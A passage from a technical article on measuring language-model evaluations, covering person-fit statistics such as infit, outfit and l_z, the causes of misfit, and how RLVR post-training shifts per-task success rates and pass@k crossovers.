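| Base | 4 × 20 = 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
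| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 × 20 = 80 | 4 × 12 = 48 | 20 × 12 = 240 | 368 |

A model that followed the Rasch formula exactly would still make some Guttman errors, because the formula only gives probabilities. With the difficulties used earlier (−2, 0 and 3), a model with an expected score of 68 should make about 91 Guttman errors. F makes none and C makes about four times the expected number, so the two models depart from the formula in opposite directions even though their accuracy is equal.

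Each of C's 288 additional errors involves a hard task that the base model could never solve, so its high count doesn't mean that it became less reliable. Post-training can therefore make a model's fit much worse without making the model worse at anything.

### Infit, outfit and l_z

A Guttman error counts the same whether the two tasks differ slightly or enormously in difficulty. Statistics based on IRT instead weigh each result by how surprising it is. Write *Pᵢ* for the success probability that the formula predicts at the respondent's estimated ability. Two common statistics compare the squared prediction errors with the size that the formula expects:

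outfit = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*xᵢ* − *Pᵢ*)² / [*Pᵢ*(1 − *Pᵢ*)]

infit = Σᵢ (*xᵢ* − *Pᵢ*)² / Σᵢ *Pᵢ*(1 − *Pᵢ*)

Both have an expected value of about 1. Higher values mean the results are more erratic than the formula predicts, and lower values mean they are more orderly. A single unexpected result can strongly affect outfit. At F's and C's estimated ability, a failure on an easy task adds 17.4 to the outfit sum and a pass on a hard task adds 8.5, while a pass on a medium task adds only 0.4. Infit gives more weight to tasks near the respondent's ability, so isolated unexpected results affect it less.

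The most widely used statistic, *l_z*, starts from the log-likelihood of the whole set of results:

*l* = Σᵢ [*xᵢ* log *Pᵢ* + (1 − *xᵢ*) log(1 − *Pᵢ*)]

*l_z* = [*l* − E(*l*)] / √Var(*l*)

E(*l*) and Var(*l*) are the mean and variance of *l* for a respondent who follows the formula. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, writes the same statistic in a form that is easier to interpret:

*l_z* = Σᵢ *wᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *Pᵢ*) / √[Σᵢ *wᵢ*² *Pᵢ*(1 − *Pᵢ*)], with *wᵢ* = log[*Pᵢ*/(1 − *Pᵢ*)]

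The weight *wᵢ* is positive for tasks that the respondent is expected to pass and negative for tasks that it is expected to fail. Unexpected failures and unexpected passes therefore both lower *l_z*, and a strongly negative value indicates misfit. Infit and outfit are in the same family but use different weights.

The following table gives the statistics for a run in which each model passes exactly its average number of tasks in each tier. The last column uses a correction explained below.

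| Model | Infit | Outfit | *l_z* | Corrected *l_z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| F | 0.71 | 0.45 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| C | 2.03 | 2.31 | −5.9 | −6.7 |

These statistics agree with the Guttman counts. About 64% of C's negative total in *l_z* comes from passing hard tasks and only 16% from failing easy ones, so an evaluator who took −5.9 as a sign of carelessness would be mostly wrong. It's better to examine failures on easy tasks and passes on hard tasks separately.

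### Five causes of the same misfit

A low *l_z* shows that the results are unlikely under the formula but not why. At least five causes can produce it:

- **Careless lapses.** The model can do an easy task but sometimes fails it at random.
- **Memorized hard tasks.** The answers were in the model's training data.
- **Wrong answer keys.** The model solves an easy task, but the benchmark marks the answer as wrong.
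- **A second skill.** Some tasks depend on an ability that the overall θ doesn't capture, which is a form of the model-by-task interaction.
- **A task order that suits other models.** The difficulty ranking comes from people or models that find different things hard.

Four checks can tell these causes apart. The table applies if any memorization or new skill came from post-training and is therefore absent from the base model.

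| Cause | Run the tasks again | Reword the tasks | Check the answer keys | Take the task order from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless lapses | Failures move to other tasks | Failures still move around | Keys are right | Misfit remains |
| Memorized hard tasks | Same tasks pass | Passes mostly disappear | Keys are right | Misfit remains |
| Wrong answer keys | Same tasks fail | Same tasks fail | Keys are wrong | Misfit usually disappears |
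| Second skill | Same pattern | Same pattern | Keys are right | Misfit remains |
| Order that suits other models | Same pattern | Same pattern | Keys are right | Misfit disappears |

Of the five causes of misfit, an evaluator can identify lapses by repeating runs, memorized tasks by rewording them, and wrong answer keys by checking them. The remaining two are a second skill and an unsuitable task order. To distinguish these, the evaluator can rank the tasks by the base model's own success rates. If the misfit disappears, the original order was the problem. If it remains, post-training changed which tasks are hard for the model. The evaluator can confirm this with new tasks that need the same skill.

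Rewording test questions can reveal contamination only if the results are compared with those of a clean model. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared accuracy on original and paraphrased questions, using results from versions of Llama-2-7b that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, even clean models did about 21 points worse on the paraphrases, because the paraphrases were harder. They therefore subtracted the clean base model's gap from each trained model's gap. The remaining gap averaged 18.7 points for models trained on the original test questions and −1.2 points for models trained only on the legitimate training questions.

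An evaluator who compares a model before and after post-training already has a base model whose result can be subtracted, although that model may have seen some of the questions too. The check also missed models trained on the paraphrases, which appeared clean because their gap was −9.1 points. Testing them on newly written questions revealed the problem, since their accuracy was 33.4 points higher on the paraphrases.

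Wrong answer keys can also help detect memorization. In Land and Bikel's audit, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the keys flagged as wrong 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. A model is unlikely to match wrong keys this often unless it has seen the benchmark or its developers tuned it to similar data. Land and Bikel consider both explanations plausible and note that the answers alone can't distinguish them.

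Ranking tasks by estimated difficulty can be misleading even when every answer key is correct. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that estimated difficulty was lower for questions that had leaked onto the web and higher for questions with writing errors. If most models in a calibration group have memorized a hard question, it will look easy, and a model that never saw it and gets it wrong will seem to have failed an easy one.

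*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual grammar test, is an extreme case. Its developers chose sentences that a fixed panel of models misjudged, and panel members and models with similar judgments then scored below chance. Those scores reflect how the test was built more than careless errors.

Evaluators can identify inconsistent failures without ranking tasks by other models' results if they pair each hard question with an easier version of the same problem. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) did this for mathematics, programming and instruction following. In one pair, both questions start from the same facts about George's pears and bananas. A model that solves the hard version but fails the easy one is inconsistent, though evaluators still need repeated runs to tell whether the failure was a lapse.

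### Estimated abilities, short tests and narrow tests

Evaluators often treat *l_z* as a standard normal variable. Under this assumption, flagging values below −1.64 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. The assumption is accurate only when the respondent's true ability is known and the test is very long.

In practice, the evaluator estimates ability from the same results whose fit is in question. The estimate shifts to accommodate part of any misfit, so *l_z* varies less than a standard normal variable, and the usual cutoff flags too few respondents. Snijders published a correction in 2001. Sinharay derived it again in 2026 by a more direct route, and after finding an error in the journal version, released a corrected article in October 2026. In Sinharay's version, the correction replaces the variance under the square root with

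Σᵢ *wᵢ*² *Pᵢ*(1 − *Pᵢ*) − (Σᵢ *Pᵢ*′ *wᵢ*)² / *I*(θ)

where *Pᵢ*′ is the slope of the success curve at θ and *I*(θ) is the test's Fisher information. The subtracted term is the variation that disappears when θ is fitted to the results. For F and C, the variance falls from 31.5 to 24.9, which moves C's *l_z* from −5.9 to −6.7. Snijders's formula has an additional term for some ability estimates other than maximum likelihood. Sinharay's drops it, because it becomes negligible on long tests.

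Short tests can also distort the distribution of *l_z*. *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics* (Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly, 2024) gives the example of a 12-question test on which the distribution has a long negative tail. When ability is also estimated, strict cutoffs produce too many false alarms and lenient ones too few. The paper proposes three corrections that account for both the short test and the estimated ability. An evaluator can also simulate thousands of sets of results from the fitted formula and take the cutoff from those. This takes little compute, because the simulation only draws passes and failures, without running the language model again.

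No correction can make *l_z* informative when all the tasks are equally difficult. Suppose a benchmark consists only of the 40 easy tasks, and they all have the same difficulty. Under the Rasch formula, every task has the same weight *wᵢ*, and the prediction errors sum to zero at the estimated ability, so the uncorrected *l_z* is always 0. A model that fails four of the tasks gets a lower ability estimate than one that fails two, but neither shows any misfit. Adaptive tests have a similar weakness, because they choose tasks that the model should pass about half the time, and *wᵢ* is close to 0 for those tasks.

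Armstrong, Stoumbos and colleagues (2007), in *On the Performance of the lZ Person-Fit Statistic*, used simulations to measure how much the range of question difficulty affects detection. Their test had 121 questions and a 5% false-alarm rate. They gave 18 randomly chosen questions a 20% chance each of a correct answer to imitate careless examinees, and marked 18 randomly chosen answers as correct to imitate cheating. The table gives the share of these examinees that *l_z* detected when ability was estimated.

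| Simulated behavior | Range of difficulty | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Careless, ability 1 | −2.7 to 2.7 | 90% |
| Careless, ability 1 | 0 to 2.7 | 14% |
| Careless, ability 1 | 1 to 2.7 | 4% |
| Cheating, ability −1 | −2.7 to 2.7 | 56% |
| Cheating, ability −1 | −2.7 to 0 | 4% |
| Cheating, ability −1 | −2.7 to −1 | 0.02% |

Detecting lapses requires easy questions, and detecting unearned passes requires hard ones.

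Lapses are also harder to detect with fewer tasks. The model with a 10% lapse rate from the previous section would have a corrected *l_z* of about −3.7 in a typical run of 100 tasks. With ten tasks in the same proportions, the statistic would be about −1.2, which isn't enough to flag the model.

All of these calculations treat the task difficulties as known. For language models, researchers usually estimate them from the results of dozens of models, or at most a few hundred, many of which are closely related. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested how stable such estimates are by splitting its 192 models into two halves. It selected the 25 questions with the highest estimated discrimination in one half. On two safety benchmarks, these questions kept only 28% and 38% of that discrimination in the other half. Statistical assumptions that discourage extreme values raised these figures to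 68% and 76%. Near-copies of the same model make the problem worse because they add little new information. Land and Bikel selected their 114 models so that no two had results with a correlation of 0.8 or higher, and other researchers could easily do the same.

### Misfit in language models

The largest set of person-fit results on capability tests comes from Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*. They gave 71 models 1,100 medical questions, 100 from each of 11 topics in the US medical licensing exam. They removed questions that didn't fit their topic, which left 645, and fitted a separate two-parameter formula to each topic. For each model on each topic, they calculated Z_h, a form of *l_z*, and flagged values below −1.96.

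Flagged combinations appeared at every level of ability and accuracy but were most common among weak models. Most weak models that correctly answered at least three very hard questions (those that fewer than 20% of models got right) fell below the cutoff. Luo, Wu and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to question format. Guessing is a simpler explanation for at least some of it, since the questions are multiple choice and the two-parameter formula doesn't account for guessing. Each topic also had only 31 to 69 questions, few enough for the statistical problems above to matter.

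Luo, Wu and colleagues also compared accuracy across five tiers of difficulty. GPT-5's accuracy fell steadily as the questions got harder. Codex-mini, the third-best model, got 88.5% of the "extremely easy" questions right but 98.1% of the "easy" ones. They call any model with such a reversal difficulty-insensitive, and they classify 35 of the 71 models this way.

That label is too broad, because for 11 of the 35 the reversal was one percentage point or less, and for five of those it rounds to zero. Codex-mini's reversal of 9.6 points is probably too large to be chance, since the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points if each tier had about 130 questions. But 21 models, most of them in the stronger half, did worse on the easiest tier than on the next one. When so many models share a reversal, the questions are a more likely cause than each model's carelessness.

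The way IRT defines difficulty could produce this pattern by itself. In the two-parameter formula, a task with low discrimination can have a very low estimated difficulty even though strong models sometimes fail it. For example, a model with an ability of 2, close to codex-mini's, should have a 92% chance of passing a question with a difficulty of −4 and a discrimination of 0.4, but a 99% chance of passing one with a difficulty of −1 and a discrimination of 1.5. If the tiers follow estimated difficulty, codex-mini's reversal may not be misfit.

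Each model answered each question once at temperature zero, so the results can't show whether codex-mini would fail on different questions in a new run. Luo, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern doesn't establish its cause. But in their practical advice they treat sensitivity to format as the cause and recommend different prompts and robustness tests for these models. Running the easiest tier several more times and checking its answer keys would be a better first step.

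Misfit is easier to interpret when researchers create it on purpose. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* instructed models to be extremely cautious on some or all questions of a safety test. At a 10% false-alarm rate, *l_z* flagged at least 90% of runs when the instruction applied to only some questions, but 35% when it applied to all of them. A change that affects all tasks alike mostly looks like a change in ability, so a similar gain in reliability on all tasks could also leave person fit almost unchanged.

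An older study shows that results depend heavily on the source of the task order. *GAOKAO-EVAL* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on China's 2024 college entrance exam. The models were released before the exam, so they couldn't have seen the questions. Experienced graders marked the written answers. The models' scores barely fell as questions got harder, and they varied widely among questions of similar difficulty. The Rasch curve had an *R*² of −0.23 in one analysis and −0.22 in another, so it predicted the scores worse than their average would have.

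Lei and colleagues interpret this as a gap between high scores and humanlike ability. However, their difficulty ratings closely followed human judgment, so the poor fit could mean that different questions are hard for models and for people. Their follow-up supports this explanation, since the mismatch shrank when they measured difficulty by how much reasoning OpenAI's o1 model needed. The models tested are now old, but any evaluation that relies on human difficulty ratings has the same ambiguity.

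Results can also be too orderly. In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) had gpt-oss-120b answer a survey as 1,300 different Korean adults. The survey had 14 questions about computer and phone skills, which they had calibrated on 6,245 real adults. They calculated infit for each question, not for each respondent. Infit was between 0.45 and 0.68 on 12 of the 14 questions for the simulated respondents, compared with 0.80 to 1.27 on all 14 for people. When the model answered again for 200 of the same simulated respondents, its answers varied only about a third as much as the human calibration implied.

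The other two questions, both about scanning for malware, had infit values of 1.46 and 1.78. The model treated this skill as much harder than people did. When Song and Hong re-estimated the difficulties from the model's own answers, the two values fell to 0.73 and 1.08. So an unsuitable difficulty order made a highly predictable model look erratic on two questions. These are self-ratings, with no right or wrong answers, so they provide no evidence about failure floors. They do show that a low infit isn't a sign of quality, because a model that always fails the same hard tasks and always passes the rest also has a low infit.

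### Person fit before and after post-training

No published study seems to have compared person fit before and after post-training. The closest is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), which compared several model families and found that larger and further trained models still made errors on tasks that people find easy. But it judged difficulty by human standards and didn't calculate person-fit statistics, so its result can't show whether post-training brought a model's failures closer to the expected order.

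A before-and-after study would first have to show that a change in fit isn't a side effect of higher ability. In the previous section's example of a model with a 10% lapse rate, one kind of training raised its ability from 3 to 5.1 and left the lapse rate unchanged. Its corrected *l_z* would fall from about −3.7 to −6.3, because the same lapses are more surprising in a stronger model. A fall in *l_z* therefore doesn't mean that the model lapses more often. If training removed the lapses instead, *l_z* would rise to about 0.

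The study would also have to report unexpected failures on easy tasks separately from unexpected passes on hard ones, using the same tasks and a fixed difficulty order taken from other models. The passes on hard tasks would support a claim of new capability only if they recurred in repeated runs and survived rewording. The failures on easy tasks would have to become rarer over many runs to support a claim of fewer lapses, because even the unchanged base model has about a 1.5% chance of passing all 40 easy tasks in a single run.

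## How post-training changes success rates on individual tasks

Models F and C are invented extremes. Researchers test which one real post-training resembles by running the same tasks many times before and after training and comparing the success rates on each task. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers and training rewards the correct ones. The studies find both kinds of gain. They also find that the trained model never solves a few tasks that the base model could sometimes solve, which happens with neither F nor C.

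### Sharpening or new solutions

In GRPO, a common form of RLVR, the model attempts each training task several times, often eight. Training then raises the probability of the attempts that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. If all the attempts fail, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from them. With RLVR alone, the model can therefore learn only from successes it already produces.

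In 2025, Yue and colleagues started a dispute over how post-training changes success rates with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Their main evidence, as Yang (2026) summarizes it in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, was a reversal called a pass@k crossover, where *k* is the number of attempts per task. Models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) were ahead of their base models at one attempt, but the base models had overtaken them by *k* = 256. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR "sharpens" a model, making solutions it could already produce more likely without adding new ones.

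*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) supports this view with a different kind of evidence. On four years of problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, replacing only 4.3–4.7% of the tokens recovered 85–100% of the pass@1 gain from reinforcement learning. The gain seems to depend on a few decisions, and the base model seems able to supply most of the remaining reasoning.

Other studies report that training does add solutions. In *KARL* (2026), Databricks trained a search agent that beat its base model at every *k* tested. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models.

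Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines an expansion as a task that the trained model can solve and the base model can't solve with any number of attempts. No finite experiment can establish that the base model would never succeed, and *p* is rarely exactly 0 when a decoder samples from the whole vocabulary, because almost every text has some tiny probability. In practice, "new" means that the base model failed every time in a stated number of runs.

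### Two views of the same change

The effects on pass@k and pass^k both follow from how training changes the distribution of *p* over tasks. Let F_P(*u*) be the share of tasks with a success probability of at most *u* before training, and F_Q(*u*) the same share after training. Integration by parts turns the average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ before training into *k* ∫ (1 − *u*)^(*k*−1) F_P(*u*) d*u*, with *u* running from 0 to 1. Subtracting the same expression for the trained model gives

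change in pass@*k* = *k* ∫ (1 − *u*)^(*k*−1) [F_P(*u*) − F_Q(*u*)] d*u*

Yang uses this identity, as do Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, with the sign of the bracket reversed. For pass^k, the average of *p*ᵏ before training is *k* ∫ *u*^(*k*−1) [1 − F_P(*u*)] d*u*. The ones cancel when we subtract, so

change in pass^*k* = *k* ∫ *u*^(*k*−1) [F_P(*u*) − F_Q(*u*)] d*u*

The two formulas differ only in their weights. At *k* = 1 both weights equal 1, so each integral is the gain in accuracy. At *k* = 8, half of the weight for pass@k lies below *u* = 0.083, and half of that for pass^k lies above 0.917. Pass@k therefore depends mostly on changes near *p* = 0, and pass^k on changes near *p* = 1.

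In the shared example, F moves 40 tasks from 0.5 to 0.7 and 40 from 0.9 to 1.0, so its bracket is 0.4 over those two ranges and 0 elsewhere. C moves 20 tasks from 0 to 0.6, so its bracket is 0.2 over that range and 0 elsewhere. The area under each bracket is 0.12, which is the gain in accuracy for both F and C. With the weights for *k* = 8, F gains 0.002 in pass@8 and 0.25 in pass^8, while C gains 0.20 in pass@8 and 0.003 in pass^8.

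Yang and Liu both show that the change in pass@k can switch sign at most as often as the bracket does, so a crossover requires the bracket to change sign. The same argument works for pass^k. Suppose training leaves more tasks near *p* = 0 but raises average accuracy, and the bracket changes sign only once. The base model then has the higher pass@k once *k* is large enough. But pass^k, which measures dependable success, improves at every *k*, because a larger *k* puts more weight on high values of *p*, where the trained model is better.

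Evaluators can only estimate the true distribution of success probabilities across tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that tasks with identical success probabilities can have different observed pass rates after a limited number of runs. Observed rates are therefore more spread out than true ones. If an evaluator runs each task fewer times after training than before, the distribution can seem to widen even when the true probabilities have not changed.

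### Testing whether a crossover is real

To establish a crossover, an evaluator has to show that the trained model is ahead at some smaller *k* and behind at some larger one. Yang tests the whole curve at once, because estimates at neighboring values of *k* reuse the same runs and separate error bars don't account for this. For each task, Yang calculates the difference between the two models' pass@k estimates at every *k*. Yang then simulates sampling noise 4,000 times, each time multiplying each task's deviation from the average difference by a random number that is the same for that task at every *k*. The simulations give a band that should contain the entire true curve 95% of the time. Yang counts a crossover as supported only if the band is entirely above zero at some smaller *k* and entirely below zero at some larger *k*.

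Most visible crossovers fail this test. Yang applied it to nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Those four all fell behind their base models between *k* = 25 and *k* = 74, but only one, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, passed the test. It passed narrowly, and no longer did after a correction for testing several models. These failures are weak evidence against a crossover, though. With 1,000 tasks and 256 runs per task, the test has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a loss as small as the one estimated for ProRL-1.5B, one of the models.

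The token limit can affect measured success rates more than the training does. The checker marks an answer wrong if the limit cuts it off, and base models often write longer answers than trained ones. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model on the same 1,000 mathematics problems at three token limits.

| Token limit | Base answers cut off | Trained answers cut off | Change in pass@1 | Change at the largest *k* | Crossover |
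|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 (*k* = 64) | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 (*k* = 256) | Visible, unsupported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 (*k* = 64) | Supported |

Here a tight token limit hid the crossover and inflated the gain in accuracy. About 60% of the 19.1-point gain disappeared once the base model had enough tokens to finish. On programming tasks, a tight limit instead made the post-trained models look worse. With 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL both had a higher pass@1 than the base model, and the results did not support a crossover. With 2,000 tokens, the limit cut off 61–82% of their answers and 50% of the base model's, and both scored below the base model at every *k* up to 64.

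For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training set and ran each one 128 times per model, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The changes are in percentage points.

| Trained model | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@128 | Supported crossover | First loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes | *k* between 11 and 61 |
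| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes | *k* between 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No | None seen |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No | Not established |

The limit still cut off 7.8% of the 1.5B base model's answers but less than 1% of its trained versions' answers. This puts the base model at a disadvantage, so it can't explain the two crossovers. The two 7B models show that a crossover isn't inevitable, at least up to *k* = 128. But this doesn't show that larger models avoid crossovers, because the 7B models differ from the 1.5B models in training data and method as well as size, and all four are small by current standards.

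### Tasks locked onto a wrong answer

Yang found that two tasks with the same *p* before training often have different *p* afterwards, so training doesn't change *p* by the same rule for every task. The 1.5B base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 runs. The trained model, ProRL, solved one in 105 of 128 runs and the other in none. If the second problem's *p* had stayed at 14/128, the chance of 128 failures in a row would have been less than one in a million. The difference also appeared in both halves of the data, where ProRL solved the first problem in 53 and 52 of 64 runs and never solved the second.

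Unequal changes across tasks have opposite effects on pass@k and pass^k. Suppose two tasks start at *p* = 0.1, and training raises one to 0.8 and lowers the other to 0. The average success rate rises from 0.1 to 0.4, but pass@32 falls from 0.97 to 0.5. If both tasks had risen to 0.4 instead, pass@32 would be almost 1, but pass^8 would be less than 0.001, compared with 0.08 after the unequal change.

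Yang calls a task locked if the base model solved it at least once and the trained model never did. On the 1,060 problems, DeepScaleR and ProRL each had 33 locked tasks, or 3.1%. By Yang's figures, they also solved about 12 and 11 tasks, respectively, that the base model never solved in 128 runs. The loss in pass@128 equals the number of locked tasks minus the number of newly solved ones. Still, the average hard task improved once Yang allowed for different outcomes among tasks with the same starting *p*.

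Some of the 33 are probably due to chance. If a task has a *p* of 1/128 in both models, the trained model will fail all 128 runs 37% of the time. Among the 27 tasks that the base model solved exactly once, DeepScaleR never solved 59% and ProRL never solved 44%, which is not far above 37%. Yang also reports that the crossovers disappear when the locked tasks are removed, but at *k* = 128 they must, because only those tasks count against the trained model there.

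Other evidence shows that many of the losses are real. Yang ran the 22 locked tasks for ProRL at the 16,000-token limit many more times, and 13 still had no success in 4,352 runs. Nearly half of those runs used the full vocabulary, which rules out the possibility that the decoder had just discarded the necessary low-probability tokens. More than 99% of the answers on locked tasks ended normally, so neither the token limit nor a formatting error explains the failures.

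On locked tasks, the trained models mostly repeat one wrong answer. The most common wrong answer made up 51–58% of responses in the 32,000-token test, compared with 32% on other tasks of similar difficulty. In half the cases, this was also the base model's most common wrong answer. In one problem, the trained model wrote that certain corner regions overlap, the step needed to reach the correct answer, 179/250. It then treated this step as doubtful and answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 runs.

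ProRL often failed on locked tasks even when given the start of a correct solution. Yang took the base model's correct solutions to nine of these tasks and had ProRL continue them from various points. ProRL never reached the right answer when given the first 128 tokens. When given the first 4,096, it succeeded in 17.2% of runs but still never solved five of the nine tasks.

### Why rare solutions disappear

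An idealized form of reinforcement learning would not lose any solutions. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, gives the formula for exact training with a penalty for moving away from the base model:

new *p* = *p*e^β / (*p*e^β + 1 − *p*)

Here β sets the strength of the training, which multiplies the odds of success on every task by e^β, so every *p* between 0 and 1 increases. Zhou therefore attributes the losses to the small number of attempts in real training.

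If a task's *p* is 0.01, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time. The task then has almost no direct influence on training, but updates from easier tasks still change the parameters it shares with them. According to Zhou, these changes can make the rare correct solution even rarer before training rewards it. Zhou tested a remedy that keeps the model close to the base model on tasks where the base model failed all eight attempts. Over three training runs, the remedy improved both pass@1 and success with many attempts compared with ordinary GRPO, which fits the explanation.

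Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied the same problem by training small models from scratch on text puzzles. In the puzzles, a key usually opens a chest, but after it has failed a few times, a hammer is the better choice. The researchers controlled how often the original training data showed this switch. When the switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 training runs learned it, and training removed a quarter to a half of the switch's remaining probability. With four or eight times as much training at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it.

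The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win predicted success. The chance of success was 10% with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80. A failure to learn a rare solution can therefore result from too little training, although these puzzles are far simpler than ordinary language tasks.

A model trained on written solutions doesn't have to find a correct one by chance first. Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four versions of GRPO and, separately, with fine-tuning on written solutions, then tested the resulting models on 3,000 new problems with *k* up to 4,096. The best-documented GRPO version gained 23 points in pass@1, and fine-tuning gained 12. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model, starting at values of *k* between 178 and 234. At *k* = 4,096, they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, while the fine-tuned model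 still solved 24 more.

The test supports a full crossover for only one of the GRPO versions, and none of the four losses at *k* = 4,096 is statistically clear by itself. Fine-tuning's lead is clear at every *k*. In an earlier evaluation of the same models, the base model averaged 18.2 different answers per problem, compared with 8.6 after fine-tuning and 4.0–4.4 after GRPO. This suggests that fine-tuning kept more alternative solutions available than GRPO did. But the fine-tuning examples also included reference solutions that the model hadn't found on its own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

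### When a gain in pass@1 has a price

Liu's October 2026 theorem sets out conditions under which a gain in accuracy must lower success on some task. It describes a model as choosing among a fixed set of strategies that many tasks share. If the model uses strategy *j* with probability *wⱼ*, and that strategy solves task *i* with probability *qᵢⱼ*, then

*pᵢ* = Σⱼ *wⱼqᵢⱼ*

Training multiplies each strategy's probability *wⱼ* by e^(τ*fⱼ*), where *fⱼ* is the strategy's average success over all tasks and τ is the amount of training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This shifts probability toward strategies that work well on average.

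The theorem first assumes that, for each strategy, some tasks can be solved only by that strategy. Any shift in probability between strategies then lowers success on the tasks that depend on the strategies that lost probability. It is also enough for each strategy to be far better than the others on some tasks. To guarantee a crossover, the theorem also assumes that the hardest tasks can be solved only by strategies whose average success is below the base model's accuracy.

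For example, suppose strategy A always solves 90 of 100 tasks and strategy B always solves the other 10. The base model uses A 60% of the time and B otherwise, so its accuracy is 58%. Training raises A's share to 90% and accuracy to 82%, but *p* on the 10 tasks that need B falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The base model therefore has the higher pass@k from *k* = 4 onward. Training lowers pass@8 from 99.8% to 95.7% and raises pass^8 from 1.5% to 38.7%.

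Raising average success doesn't require a loss on any task if one strategy is at least as good as every other on every task, since the model can use that strategy more. A loss can also be avoided when different strategies are best on different tasks. Liu gives an example with three strategies, each the best on one task, where moving probability to a good all-round strategy raises average success without hurting any task.

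The subtitle of Liu's paper overstates what happens in real training when it says that every gain in pass@1 lowers pass@k. The theorem assumes that training only changes the probabilities of strategies the base model already has, so it can't settle whether training creates new ones. It does explain how a crossover can arise without damage to the strategies, and why losses depend on how much tasks have in common. If every task had its own separate set of probabilities, full training would never lower any *p*.

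### Evidence of newly solvable tasks

The best argument that post-training creates new capability concerns tasks with several steps. If a task needs five independent steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.3, it solves the task 0.24% of the time. If the probability for each step rises to 0.7, it solves the task 17% of the time. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in invented algebra systems, whose problems the models couldn't have seen before. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on problems with two to five operations.

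Of the tasks that a base model had failed in all 128 runs, 22.6% had a success rate of at least 12.5% after training, with an average of about 60%. The success rate on whole problems closely followed the product of the success rates on their steps. This partly reconciles the two sides of the dispute. Training made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, and tasks that had been out of practical reach became solvable. Whether a gain counts as reliability or capability can therefore depend on how much work the evaluator counts as one task.

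Search tasks also combine steps. Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool and ran each test task 64 times. One group of 100 questions needed two searches, the second of which depended on the result of the first. Reinforcement learning raised the number of solvable questions in this group from 77 to 81, as five became solvable and one stopped being solvable. On 100 mathematics problems without the tool, three became solvable and three stopped being solvable.

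Zhai and colleagues call this a substantial expansion specific to sequential searches. Their counts don't support that distinction, because reinforcement learning also gained five questions and lost one in another group, where the two searches were independent. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Together, the two groups have ten gains and two losses, which is moderate evidence of an expansion.

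Fine-tuning did worse here, unlike in Yang's experiment. The model fine-tuned on 200 expert examples gained three of the sequential questions and lost seven, so fine-tuning on examples doesn't always preserve rare solutions.

Databricks reports larger gains in *KARL*. After three rounds of training on biomedical report writing, the agent's average score with one attempt matched the base model's best-of-eight score, and its best-of-two score was higher than the base model's best-of-sixteen. The results show that the trained agent is better over any number of attempts that most users would make. They don't rule out that it has lost some rare solutions, because the comparison ends at *k* = 16 and several of the crossovers in Yang's tests came at larger *k*.

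Cai and colleagues tested pass@*k* up to *k* = 256. Their method first runs the model on each training task up to 256 times to find tasks at the edge of its ability. It then fine-tunes the model on teacher-written solutions to about 20 of these tasks and continues with ordinary GRPO. They repeated this cycle three times for each of five base models. Ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, while the new method raised it by 9.8 points. Because the teacher's solutions came from outside the model, this result doesn't contradict the view that RLVR alone mostly sharpens abilities the model already has.

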